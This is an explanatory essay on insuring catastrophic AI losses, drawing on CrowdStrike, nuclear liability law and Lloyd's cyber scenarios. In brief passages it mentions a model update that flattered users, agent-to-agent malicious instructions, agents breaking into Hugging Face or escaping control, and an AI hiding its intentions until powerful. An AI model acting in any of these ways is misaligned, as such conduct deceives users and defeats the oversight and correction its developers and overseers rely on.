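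Trout and colleagues cite estimates of tens of billions of dollars for US losses. Parametrix, an insurer that specialises in cloud outages, estimated soon after the event that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, had lost $5.4 billion directly and that cyber policies would pay 10% to 20% of it. CyberCube's first estimate of the insured loss worldwide was $400 million to $1.5 billion. If the economic loss was $20 billion, insurers bore 2% to 7.5% of it. Their actual share would be lower, because the insured loss is worldwide and the $20 billion covers only the United States. Insurers bear about 38% of losses from natural disasters.

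The insured share is low because many companies have no policy, limits are often small, and cover for lost business typically starts only after a waiting period of several hours. By the estimates Trout and colleagues collect, insurance pays for between 1% and 10% of cyber losses across the economy, and even companies with a policy recover only 28% of their losses in the average breach. The CrowdStrike outage would therefore appear as a loss of around $1 billion on a curve of insured losses, and as at least 20 times that on a curve of economic losses. The insured loss is less than a tenth of the roughly $16 billion that insurers collect in cyber premiums each year.

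Neither curve could give it a reliable return period. If it was the only event of its kind in 20 years of relevant records, the obvious estimate of its rate is 1 in 20 years, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 4 years to 1 in 800. Counting a similar past event or using a longer record would change the estimate.

An AI failure might also be worse in ways that can't be estimated from the CrowdStrike outage. The crashed computers showed a blue screen at once, and CrowdStrike had a fix within hours, although restarting the machines took days. Trout and colleagues observe that AI agents often fail silently, because an agent can go on producing plausible but wrong work. According to Actuarial Review, the researcher Tom Johansmeyer thinks cyber events have lower maximum losses because they are reversible. Jess Fung of the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter doubts that this will hold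 for AI. She cites ChatGPT's false claim that a Norwegian man had murdered his children, which OpenAI could apparently block from appearing but not erase from its data. Wrong payments and medical decisions would also be harder to reverse than a crash.

### Does AI create a new accumulation risk?

Insurance works because most losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of an AI failure that costs the insurer $10 million. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, totaling $1 billion, and its losses will be between $0.8 billion and $1.2 billion in about 95% of years. If instead all 10,000 companies rely on one model that has a 1% chance a year of failing them all, the average loss is still $1 billion a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $100 billion in about one year in 100. It can't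 control this accumulation risk by selling more policies to companies that rely on the same model, because each one adds to the loss when the model fails.

The real market is somewhere between the two cases. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for more than 80% of business use of large AI models, according to market data that Trout and colleagues cite. They describe a fault that reached all of a model's users at once, OpenAI's 2025 update to make GPT-4o more agreeable. OpenAI withdrew the update a week later, after many users found that it flattered them and reinforced their delusions. Bolivar reports in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* that the reinsurance broker also warns that a flaw in a widely used model could cause losses in many industries and countries at once.

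Guy Carpenter, by contrast, argued in 2025 that AI alone did not create the kind of single point of failure that matters to catastrophe models, though its analysts expected AI to make cyberattacks more frequent and more severe. Rich McCauley, one of the analysts, told Actuarial Review that the two leading vendors of cyber catastrophe models, CyberCube and Cyence, agreed. The reasoning was that companies didn't use AI widely enough, or depend on it for enough of their revenue, for it to be a single point of failure.

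This judgement depended on how much companies relied on AI at the time, so it could be right in 2025 and wrong later. Company spending on the most advanced AI models grew by more than 300% that year. By 2026, Laux and colleagues at CyberCube were describing thousands of organisations as reliant on a handful of models, and had made AI as a single point of failure one of the four parts of their framework. They cautioned that the important questions about how far companies depend on AI are hard to answer from outside. CyberCube sells catastrophe models, so it may gain from the view that new ones are needed.

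Some of the disagreement is about which kind of failure to expect. Customers notice immediately when a provider's service goes down, and Trout and colleagues report that most application developers keep backup arrangements with a second provider. Providers also run several families of models that fail in different ways. These precautions should greatly reduce the loss from an outage, unless so many customers switch at once that the other providers can't cope. They help much less when a model keeps working but gives subtly wrong answers, because nothing prompts customers to switch.

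Under pressure from the US government, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 three days after its release in June 2026, then restored it on 1 July with new safeguards. The withdrawal is a poor test of dependence, because hardly any company can have come to depend on the model within three days. The withdrawal of a model that businesses had used for a year would be a much better test.

AI could also produce many claims at once among users who don't share a model. Trout and colleagues list two possible causes, a court ruling that makes a whole class of users liable and malicious instructions that spread from agent to agent like a computer worm. So far, such attacks have appeared only in researchers' demonstrations. Agents might also set off a chain of bad reactions in one another, as trading programs have done in stock markets. Trout and colleagues estimate that no more than 50 people in the world study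 failures among interacting agents full time.

A big rise in ordinary attacks could affect an insurer's results much as a single attack on many clients would. Matthew Berninger of Marsh McLennan, Guy Carpenter's parent company, told Actuarial Review that if an attacker who managed 10 attacks a week could manage 100, it "could start to look like an aggregation". CNA's *AI advances coincide with sharp rise in cyber incidents, Marsh data shows* reports that clients notified the broker Marsh of 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October, against 48 in the last two weeks of May. Meredith Schnur, a head of cyber insurance at Marsh, attributes a significant number of them to AI, but comparing two fortnights of one broker's data can't separate AI from other causes. A rise of this kind would mostly lift the average annual loss. It would have less effect on the far end of the loss curve,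 because many separate attacks spread over the year are easier to pay for than one that hits everybody.

### Losses beyond the return period

Even a perfect loss curve can mislead insurers if they read it at only one point. For example, we can add an event D to the three invented events in the earlier table. Event D is an AI catastrophe with a 1-in-10,000 chance each year and a cost of $10 trillion. That cost is large but not absurd, since Trout and colleagues cite an estimate of about $20 trillion for US losses from the Covid-19 pandemic.

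| Event | Chance in a year | Loss | Chance × loss | Chance that the year's largest loss is at least this big | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | $1 billion | $0.1 billion | 12.2% | 8 years |
| B | 2% | $10 billion | $0.2 billion | 2.4% | 42 years |
| C | 0.4% | $100 billion | $0.4 billion | 0.41% | 244 years |
| D | 0.01% | $10 trillion | $1.0 billion | 0.01% | 10,000 years |

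The average annual loss rises from $0.7 billion to $1.7 billion, and event D accounts for 59% of it. The 1-in-250-year PML stays at $100 billion, as does the loss at every longer return period up to just short of 10,000 years, so an insurer that reported only its 250-year PML would appear as safe as before.

European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. In this table, losses reach $100 billion in only 0.41% of years, which is fewer than 1 in 200. An insurer covering all four events could therefore meet that standard with about $10 billion in capital, but it would be unable to pay for either C or D.

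Insurers also calculate the tail value at risk, which is the average loss in the years beyond a chosen return period. This measure does respond to event D. Over the worst 0.4% of years, it rises from about $100 billion to about $350 billion when D is included. But it depends on the probability assigned to D, which nobody can check. D adds $10 billion to the average annual loss if its true chance is 1 in 1,000 a year, and $0.1 billion if it is 1 in 100,000. The 250-year PML is $100 billion in either case.

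Leaving out event D can even be rational for an insurer. If its policies cap payments at $100 billion per event, it pays the same for D as for C, so D adds only $10 million a year to its expected claims instead of $1 billion. Without a cap, it would go bankrupt well before paying $10 trillion, and its customers would bear the remaining losses. A curve of insured losses can therefore be accurate for the insurer's purposes but omit nearly all of the harm from the worst event.

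### What insurers sell at the end of 2026

Insurance sold specifically for AI is small next to the possible claims. Munich Re insures against AI model errors for up to $50 million, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a *Wall Street Journal* report in the *Hindustan Times*. Trout and colleagues put typical limits in the tens of millions. Specialist AI insurers told the *Journal* that the largest AI companies may face legal liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. A $50 million policy would cover 0.5% of a $10 billion liability and 0.05% of a $100 billion one.

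George Lewin-Smith, chief executive of the AI insurer Testudo, says the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could, but it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". According to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, Anthropic warns in the registration statement for its stock market listing that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed the capacity or expertise of any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate".

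Most of these statements come from companies with an interest in them. Testudo, Munich Re and AIUC sell AI cover, brokers such as Aon and Marsh earn money arranging it, and CyberCube sells tools for pricing it. Large estimates of liability help them all find customers. Anthropic has a different motive, because a company that lists its shares has legal reasons to disclose every risk it can think of. None of these companies has published a calculation that would let an outsider check the size of the liabilities.

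More than 90% of the AI risk that insurers cover is in policies that neither include nor exclude it, according to Aon. Insurers call this silent cover, and many are now removing it. This year, Verisk's Insurance Services Office, whose standard forms are widely used, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review of state filings which found that by mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states. A filing only gives an insurer the option to use an exclusion, so the number doesn't show how many policies contain one. Marsh has told insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it will recommend other insurers to clients who face an exclusion.

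Cyber policies have changed less. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the London law firm Stewarts, finds that AI exclusions are not yet widespread in them. Typical policies cover unauthorised access whether a person or an AI gains it, so a victim of an attack like the one on Hugging Face might recover its response costs and lost business. If the victim made claims against the developer whose agents carried out the attack, the developer's own cyber policy wouldn't automatically cover them, and its professional liability policy would generally require someone to show that the developer itself had done something wrong.

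New products are starting to fill some of the gaps for smaller companies. From January 2027, the insurer Cowbell will sell small and medium-sized US businesses a separate policy covering AI agents that exceed their authority, expose data or produce unsafe results, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. Bloomberg Law notes that some AI policies cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and that others exclude systems whose behaviour the customer can't explain, which could rule out most modern AI models.

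Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, types of policy and exclusions. They found that insurers specialise, with Munich Re known for covering models whose accuracy declines over time and others for covering invented facts, copyright or deepfakes. Because they worked mainly from public descriptions and counted a threat as covered if the marketing named it, they describe their result as an upper limit on the cover that exists. Of the threats they placed beyond ordinary private insurance, they considered only one to be a new problem, the dependence of many customers on a few AI models. Aon's Kevin Kalinich argues that insurers may be able to absorb a very large AI loss at one company, but can't readily price a mistake by a model provider that affects many of their customers at once.

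The insurance industry has far more money than it offers in AI cover. Reinsurers, which insure insurers, had about $790 billion of capital in March 2026, according to the consultancy Cognizant's article *From catastrophe cycles to correlated risk* (2026). But that capital also has to cover hurricanes, earthquakes and other risks, and the $10 trillion event would cost nearly 13 times as much. Trout and colleagues think policies worth billions for a single company are possible by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. For a single catastrophe, they expect private insurers to provide limited cover up to about $50 billion and almost none beyond that. For larger losses, they look to catastrophe bonds, government backstops and mutual insurers owned by AI developers.

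## Nuclear accident insurance and the plans to copy it for AI

Mutual insurers and government backstops both have a precedent in nuclear power. In the mid-1950s, hardly any commercial reactors existed, so insurers had no record of claims from them. Utilities were unwilling to build plants without affordable cover. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which made insurance compulsory, capped what a plant owner could owe the public after an accident, and promised government money above the amount that private insurers would sell.

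### Estimating an accident that had never happened

While the bill was pending, a congressional committee asked how bad an accident could be. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power at the time, replied with *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, better known as WASH-740. Brookhaven National Laboratory did the calculations. The study assumed a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, which is small by later standards. According to the campaign group WISE International, it also assumed a site 30 miles upwind of a major city. In the worst case, the reactor loses its cooling water, and the emergency cooling and the containment building both fail. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) gives the estimated toll as 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of property damage.

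The AEC could not calculate how likely this was, so it polled experts, who put the probability at around one in a million per reactor a year. It conceded that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure. Multiplying that probability by the property damage gives an expected loss of $7,000 per reactor a year, a trivial cost for a power plant. The public focused more on the 3,400 deaths. According to Time magazine, the example probably turned more people against nuclear power than any critic's argument.

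A 1965 update produced worse figures because reactors had grown. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* puts the update's worst case at 45,000 deaths and $17 billion. Using the little operating experience available, a contractor could conclude only that the chance of a major accident was at most 1 in 500 per reactor per year. A second estimate, which combined judgement with failure data, put it between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion. If every major accident had cost $17 billion, the expected loss per reactor would have been up to $34 million a year on the first estimate and at most $170 on the second. The AEC's staff considered the estimates useless, and the agency did not release the update until a lawyer threatened to sue for it in 1973.

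By then the AEC had hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to attempt a proper calculation. His *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, was published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had replaced the AEC as regulator that January while the study was under way. Because large reactors had no record of meltdowns, Rasmussen's team worked from failures of pumps, valves and operators, which were common enough to have records. The team drew event trees, which follow the possible consequences of an initial fault such as a broken pipe, and fault trees, which trace the failure of a safety system back to failures of its parts. They then combined the probabilities along each path.

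Suppose that a reactor needs at least one of two pumps, and that each fails to start 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail 1 time in 10,000. If a power cut also disables both pumps 1 time in 1,000, the system fails about 1 time in 900. An analyst who leaves out the power cut will underestimate the failure rate by a factor of 11, even with perfect data on the pumps.

The team estimated that each reactor had a 1 in 20,000 chance per year of a core melt, in which the reactor fuel overheats and melts. It then used 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and population to calculate one exceedance-probability curve for deaths and another for dollar losses.

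| Yearly chance, one reactor | Yearly chance, 100 reactors | Deaths within about a year | Property damage (dollars of the time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200 | Fewer than 1 | Under $1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Fewer than 10 | $150 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | Fewer than 10 | $1 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | $1–14 billion |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | $1–14 billion |
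| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10 million | 3,300 | $14 billion |

WASH-740's 1957 worst case of $7 billion was worth about $13 billion in 1975 prices, so the worst case had hardly changed. But the new one had a calculated probability, which was a thousand times lower than the experts' guess.

The curve for deaths counts only people who die within about a year. For an accident with a 1-in-a-million chance, the team separately estimated 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over a few decades, which would mean about 5,100 cancers in thirty years. If all were fatal, they would cost $72 billion at the central HHS value of a statistical life, compared with about $6 billion for the property damage in today's prices. Both curves therefore omit the largest cost of such an accident.

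Rasmussen's team estimated that its probabilities could be five times too high or too low, and that property damage could be twice as large as estimated or a fifth as large. At the $1 billion point on the curve, the expected loss per reactor could therefore be anywhere from $40 to $10,000 a year. A review group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis reported to the commission in 1978 that even these ranges were generally much too narrow, and that it could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. Critics also objected to the summary, which compared the calculated risks of reactors with well-documented risks such as air crashes. The commission partially rejected the study in 1979.

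The method proved more useful than the numbers. Wellock, the commission's historian, writes that Rasmussen expected to confirm the common belief that a meltdown was a one-in-a-million event. Using fault trees, Rasmussen estimated that it was about 50 times more likely, and he traced much of the risk to small leaks, human error and single faults that disable several systems at once. In March 1979, a stuck valve and operators' mistakes melted part of the core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

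An equivalent study of AI would need failure rates for the parts of a safety system, such as the software that monitors an agent. It would also have to account for the chance that a single cause, such as a capable attacker or the AI system itself, defeats several parts at once.

### Who pays under the Price-Anderson Act

In 1957, private insurers offered $60 million of cover per plant, and the government promised $500 million more. Together, these covered 8% of the damage estimated in WASH-740. Congress has since moved most of the burden from taxpayers to the industry, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* explains.

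| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers, out of yearly premiums | $500 million per site |
| Second | The owners of 95 reactors, after the accident | $158 million per reactor, $15.0 billion in total |
| Surcharge | The same owners, if a court expects claims to exceed the first two layers | Up to 5% more, about $0.75 billion |
| Beyond that | Undecided | Whatever Congress approves |

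The first two layers total $15.5 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Beyond that, the law commits Congress only to considering whether victims need more relief, although Trout and colleagues describe the government as the third layer. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the first layer, treats its $500 million as a limit for the whole life of a site, so earlier claims reduce the cover left for later ones.

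In the second layer, each owner promises to pay a share, in instalments, if any reactor in the country has a large accident. The money isn't held in a fund beforehand. When the maximum was $121 million per reactor, the law let an owner spread it over more than six years, according to figures in an older Nuclear Regulatory Commission paper.

Claims from the Three Mile Island accident stayed within the first layer of insurance. Insurers had $140 million of cover and paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, the last of them in 2003. But this cover was only for harm to the public, and cleaning up the damaged reactor cost about $1 billion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later required owners to carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance for their own sites. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by the industry, sells it.

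In 2016, Japan's economy ministry estimated the total cost of the 2011 Fukushima meltdowns at ¥21.5 trillion, about $190 billion at the time. Some ¥8 trillion was for dismantling the reactors. The rest, about $117 billion, was for compensation, decontamination and storage of contaminated soil, and is the better comparison with Price-Anderson's cover for the public. Even with the surcharge, that cover would pay about 14% of it. Japanese law sets no cap on an operator's liability, but it required only ¥120 billion of insurance or other security, less than 1% of the public cost. The operator could not have paid the remainder, so the state had to finance it, and unlimited liability protected taxpayers no better than a cap would have.

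### Did insurers price nuclear accidents well?

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurers judged the risk of nuclear accidents well, even with so few accidents to learn from. He works for AIUC, the AI insurance start-up, though he states that it did not fund the article. He cites a 1981 study that worked backwards from premiums and found that insurers were allowing for serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 reactor-years. WASH-1400 had estimated once in 20,000. According to Trout, a 1992 study of past events showed that the insurers' estimate was more accurate.

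The 1981 study appeared two years after the Three Mile Island accident, and the premiums may have reflected that accident. Rasmussen's team had counted about 200 reactor-years of American experience by 1975, and some 50 to 70 reactors operated over the next few years, so the accident came after roughly 400 reactor-years. American plants have since run for about another 4,500 reactor-years without a second core melt. At the insurers' rate of one in 400, about 11 would be expected, compared with 0.2 at WASH-1400's rate. Owners made their plants safer after 1979, so this record isn't a clean test of either figure, but it gives no reason to prefer the insurers'.

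Estimating the probability of an accident from a premium also requires guesses. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025. If insurers expect to pay half of that in claims, and every serious accident used up the full $500 million, they would be expecting one accident per site about every 900 years. If the typical accident cost $71 million, as Three Mile Island did, they would be expecting one about every 130 years.

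Trout's better evidence is about the differences between plants. The insurers inspect each site and add a surcharge for poor engineering, and their ratings agree to some extent with the regulator's reports and with an industry safety index that is mostly private. Inspectors may well be able to tell dangerous plants from safe ones without knowing how often either kind will melt down. AI insurers could perhaps do the same by auditing developers.

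The insurers' profits are weak evidence that they priced the risk correctly, since any premium is profitable until a large claim arrives. Their $500 million is also only about 3% of the cover in the first two layers. Nobody prices the other 97% in advance, because reactor owners pay it after an accident, up to the same maximum per reactor however safe their plants are. The fees that the government once charged for its own indemnity didn't reflect safety either. They were a plant's maximum power output multiplied by a fixed number, so an owner could lower the fee only by building a smaller plant.

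Trout finds that insurers do well with dangers they know about, even if data are scarce, and badly with those they have not considered. Life insurers had included pandemics in their models and came through Covid-19 fairly well, whereas business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns. US insurers included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge before the attacks of 11 September 2001, for which they paid $32.5 billion. Insurers have already considered some AI disasters, such as an attack on infrastructure, but may not have considered others. Nuclear insurers could identify the dangers more easily because they knew that a large release of radioactivity required melted fuel.

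### Five proposals for AI

| Proposal | Who estimates the tail probability | Who pays | Where the payout stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government insurer of last resort | Experts in a regular survey, including developers | Developers through fees, then taxpayers | What the government can afford |
| Industry mutual | The mutual's own staff and its reinsurers | Member developers | The policy limit, or the members' combined means |
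| Damages for near misses | Judges and juries | The developer at fault | Its assets, or the constitutional limit on the award |
| Catastrophe bonds | Modellers, then investors | Investors | The money held in trust |
| Federal backstop | Private insurers for the lower layers, the government above | Insurers and developers, then taxpayers | The cap in the law |

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory government scheme for developers of models above a certain size. A developer would pay a fee for each training run, and the government would cover the losses that private insurers can't. An agency would estimate the harm from each disaster, and experts would estimate its probability. For the invented $10 trillion disaster in the earlier table, a fee equal to the expected loss would be $1 billion.

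The experts include the developers, who know most about their systems but have a reason to understate the risk. Trout uses a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which each expert gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. It pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than the experts predicted. Suppose that 30% say the risk of a disaster exceeds 1 in 1,000, while the average prediction was that 15% would. The score for that answer is the logarithm of 30 ÷ 15, or 0.69. The opposite answer, given by 70% against a predicted 85%, scores −0.19. People who hold a view tend to expect it to be more widespread than others do, so experts can usually expect to score highest by giving the answer they believe. The agency could also ignore a developer's own answers when it calculates that developer's fee.

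This rewards experts for honesty but not for accuracy, because the payment doesn't depend on whether the disaster happens. An insurer that underestimates a common risk loses money and corrects its price, but experts who all share a mistake would still be paid every year. Nuclear experts believed the one-in-a-million estimate for a meltdown for about two decades, and a survey of that kind in 1970 would probably have produced the same number. In a dispute around that time, General Electric put the chance of one type of shutdown failure at 1 in 400 trillion, while the AEC's staff put it at 1 in 1,000.

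Trout would use the revenue to help pay for safety research, through a formula that favours projects with many backers. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its private contributions. If four developers gave $1 million each, the project would receive $16 million, including $12 million from the government. If one developer gave $4 million, there would be no match. The formula needs protection against collusion, since a developer that split its money among four front companies would qualify for the match.

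An industry mutual would work more like the second layer of Price-Anderson. Developers would jointly own the insurer that covers them, so each would lose money from another's carelessness and would have a reason to check on the others. In his 2025 article, Trout wants the government to require cover for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude, and to forbid "pure captives", insurers owned by the one company they insure. He also hopes that a mutual could borrow experts from its members, who employ most of the people able to assess the risk.

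The nuclear promise is hard to copy for AI because 95 reactors share it, while only a few companies build the most advanced AI models. Five developers could match the $15 billion of the second layer by promising $3 billion each. To cover a $1 trillion disaster, each would need $200 billion, just as the disaster was destroying their customers' trust and their ability to raise money. The members also share an interest in a low estimate of any loss that exceeds the policy limit, since none of them would pay for the excess.

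The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a disaster too large for anyone to pay for. This approach doesn't need a large fund. If 1 in 1,000 such incidents would cost $1 trillion, an extra $1 billion per incident makes developers pay the expected cost while they can still afford it. But a jury would have to choose the probability. At 1 in 100 the award would be $10 billion, and at 1 in 100,000 it would be $10 million.

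Trout doubts that the award would improve safety, since developers might find good lawyers a better investment than precautions. He also thinks it could breach the Constitution's guarantee of due process. The Supreme Court has indicated that it will seldom accept punitive damages of ten or more times the actual harm. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face cost perhaps $30 million, on the generous estimate given earlier, so punitive damages would probably be less than $300 million. That money would go to the people harmed in the near miss, leaving nothing for the victims of a later disaster.

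Catastrophe bonds raise money from investors instead of insurers. An insurer sells, say, $100 million of bonds and puts the money in a trust. If no disaster occurs before the bonds mature, the investors get their money back, with a high rate of interest in the meantime. If a disaster occurs, the insurer keeps some or all of the $100 million to pay claims. Investors who accept 5% a year above the safe rate presumably think the yearly chance of losing everything is below 5%, because they also want a reward for bearing risk. The price therefore gives only an upper limit on their estimate of that chance.

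Trout and colleagues doubt that we would learn much about AI from such prices, since developers know far more about their systems than investors do and someone would still have to model the risk before the sale. The bonds are also expensive because the full payout has to sit in the trust from the start. They supply only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market.

A federal backstop for AI remains a proposal in the United States. In July 2026, Trout and colleagues outlined a version in which private insurers and the industry cover the first layers of losses and the government covers the excess. In return, the government could charge premiums, impose security requirements and share summary scores from its classified tests of AI models, which no private insurer could produce. They contrast Price-Anderson, on which the government has made a modest profit, with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program,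 which Congress created after insurers withdrew cover following the 2001 attacks. The terrorism program is a plain subsidy, and there is evidence that it has made policyholders less careful. The government made its profit on nuclear power by charging fees in a period without a large accident, so the profit doesn't show that the fees were high enough.

Leung and colleagues suggest judging each scheme by which obstacle to insurance it removes. Bonds, mutuals and backstops mainly provide more money. A survey of experts produces a probability, but nobody, including a court, could check it against losses.

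### Prices for a loss that nobody can collect on

None of these schemes can compensate anyone for human extinction. As Trout points out, a government would be as unable to pay after extinction as a bankrupt company. Insurance against extinction is worthless to the buyer, and since the insurer would never have to pay a claim, competition would drive the premium to zero, whatever the risk.

One reply is that a charge can change behaviour even if no one receives a payout. Trout's fee would work as a tax on risk. A developer that could halve a $1 billion fee for a training run by making the model safer would have a reason to do so. Ordinary insurance premiums have a similar effect, according to his 2025 article, even if the insurer can't tell a careful developer from a careless one. Premiums that rise with the size of a company's operations would at least discourage it from expanding too fast.

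A second reply is that smaller disasters often have the same causes as the largest one. An insurer that covered $10 billion of damage from agents escaping their developer's control would insist on better controls, which might also make a fatal escape less likely. But the premium would be based only on the smaller loss. With a 1% yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster, the expected loss is $100 million a year, whether the risk of extinction is zero or 1 in 100. The developer would still spend too little on precautions, though more than without insurance.

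Small disasters may also be poor predictors of large ones. Trout suspects that good predictors of uninsurable harm will be hard to find. If an AI system could hide its intentions until it was powerful enough to act on them, it would cause few accidents until then, and its good record would lower the premium as the danger grew. Insurance is more useful against extinction risks that come from carelessness, because carelessness usually causes small accidents first.

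Other prices might reveal extinction risk without any contract that mentions it. Extinction would wipe out the value of every long-term loan, so lenders who expected it should demand more interest. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish applied this idea to AI in a 2023 essay, *AGI and the EMH*. (The initials stand for artificial general intelligence and the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices reflect what investors know.) In a standard economic model, the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation, is approximately

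*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *γg*

where *ρ* is people's impatience, *δ* is the yearly probability of extinction, *g* is the growth of consumption per person and *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If impatience is 1%, growth is 1.5% and *γ* is 1, the rate without extinction risk is 2.5%. A 1% yearly chance of extinction, which adds up to 26% over 30 years, raises it to 3.5%. People who may not live to enjoy their savings save less and borrow more, and this drives the rate up.

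AI that made everyone much richer would also raise the rate, because people who expect to be rich have less reason to save. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish therefore argued that low long-term rates were evidence against both outcomes, and concluded that markets did not expect either within 30 years.

With *γ* at 1, an extra percentage point of interest could mean either a 1% yearly chance of extinction or an extra percentage point of growth, and the method can't separate the two. It is also too coarse to detect smaller risks. A yearly chance of extinction of 1 in 1,000, or about 3% over 30 years, would add a tenth of a percentage point to interest rates, and central banks, government borrowing and ageing populations all move long-term rates by much more.

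Critics also doubt that investors have a reason to correct the price. A trader who thinks the market underestimates the risk of a stock market crash can bet on one and collect afterwards, but a trader who expects extinction can profit only if other investors come to share the fear while there is still time to spend the money. Otherwise, the best trade is to borrow heavily and spend now, and banks limit how much anyone can borrow without collateral. Expectations about AI could also push interest rates down, since people who fear that it will take their jobs may save more.

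## A cyberattack on the payment system measured in lost GDP

Much of the cost of a large disaster never becomes an insurance claim or a legal liability, because it consists of goods and services that are never produced. Lloyd's (2023), working with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, a university research group, put the lost output from a cyberattack on a major payment system at $3.5 trillion worldwide over five years. Lloyd's has a financial interest in the subject, since its market receives more than a fifth of the world's cyber insurance premiums. Writers on AI disasters have used earlier work from the same Cambridge centre, so the method is relevant to AI disasters too.

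### Three severities and one average

In the scenario, an attack on a payment system that financial firms rely on disrupts businesses around the world. The modellers calculate GDP at risk over five years across 107 countries, at three levels of severity.

| Severity | Probability | Five-year GDP loss | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 3.32% | $2.2 trillion | $73 billion |
| Severe | 0.50% | About $9 trillion | About $46 billion |
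| Extreme | 0.12% | $16 trillion | $19 billion |
| Any of the three | 3.94% | $3.5 trillion on average | About $138 billion |

The $9 trillion loss for the severe level is calculated from the lowest, highest and average losses that Lloyd's gives. PropertyCasualty360's *Cyberattack on major payment system could cause $3.5T loss, Lloyd's says* (2023) gives the lowest loss as $2.6 trillion. The table uses the figure from Lloyd's own announcement, but the arithmetic isn't enough to tell which is right. If the lowest loss were $2.6 trillion, the severe loss would be about $6.5 trillion and the average would stay the same.

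The $3.5 trillion is the average loss if an attack happens, with the three versions weighted by their probabilities. The mildest version has 84% of the weight, so the average is much closer to $2.2 trillion than to $16 trillion. The expected loss also accounts for the chance that no attack happens. The modellers calculate it by multiplying each version's loss by its probability and adding the results, which gives $138 billion with these rounded inputs. Lloyd's publishes it as $140 billion.

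The scenario includes only three levels rather than a full exceedance-probability curve, so its expected loss does not account for an attack that cost $50 trillion.

### Five years or one?

Lloyd's says the probabilities are for the next five years, but it also describes the three levels as 1-in-30-year, 1-in-200-year and 1-in-1,000-year events, which is correct only if the probabilities are yearly. A 3.32% chance over five years is about 0.67% a year, or 1 in 150 years. The glossary in Lloyd's *Research methodology* doesn't resolve this, because it defines probability as the likelihood of the event in the next five years but gives "average annual loss" as another name for the expected loss.

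The volcano scenario in Lloyd's (2024) has the same problem. It covers eruptions near 277 cities, with losses from $1.3 trillion, for an eruption that leaves five centimetres of ash, to $4.8 trillion, for one that also brings a volcanic winter, as Tambora's 1815 eruption did. The average loss is $1.6 trillion and the expected loss is $14 billion, so the implied probability is 14 ÷ 1,600, or about 0.9%. Such an eruption should therefore happen about once in 570 years if that probability covers five years, or about once in 114 years if it covers one.

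The five-year reading has better support, since Lloyd's states it in both the cyber announcement and the glossary. On that reading, the expected loss from the payment attack is $28 billion a year rather than $140 billion. A security programme that halved the probability of the attack would then be worth $14 billion a year instead of $70 billion, which would matter to a government deciding how much to spend on prevention.

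Lloyd's puts the volcano losses at 0.2% to 0.7% of world GDP over the period. On the same scale, the average payment attack would cost about 0.5% of five years of world GDP and the extreme one a little over 2%. Lloyd's pandemic scenario, at $13.6 trillion, would cost nearly four times as much as the average payment attack.

### How an attack becomes lost output

Lloyd's describes its economic model only briefly. *Sybil Logic Bomb Cyber Catastrophe Scenario* (Ruffle, Bowman and colleagues, 2014) gives the steps in more detail for an earlier scenario from the Cambridge centre. Sybil is a fictional company with 300,000 customers and half of the world market for business databases. A malicious insider hides code in a routine upgrade, and for 15 months the code puts small errors into customers' data and backups. When the fault is discovered, nobody knows which records to trust.

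The team scored about 150 industries from 1 to 10 on how much they depended on the database. Mining scored 1, and drug companies, which use databases in clinical trials, scored 9. The team combined the scores with the share of each industry that would be using Sybil and with the revenues of 600 large companies, then averaged the results for each country. The averages showed how badly each country would suffer compared with the others, but not how large the average country's loss would be. To estimate that, the team chose cuts in productivity, share prices and consumer spending, and put them into a model of the world economy built by the consultancy Oxford Economics. The model's forecasts with and without the cuts differed by $4.5 trillion over five years.

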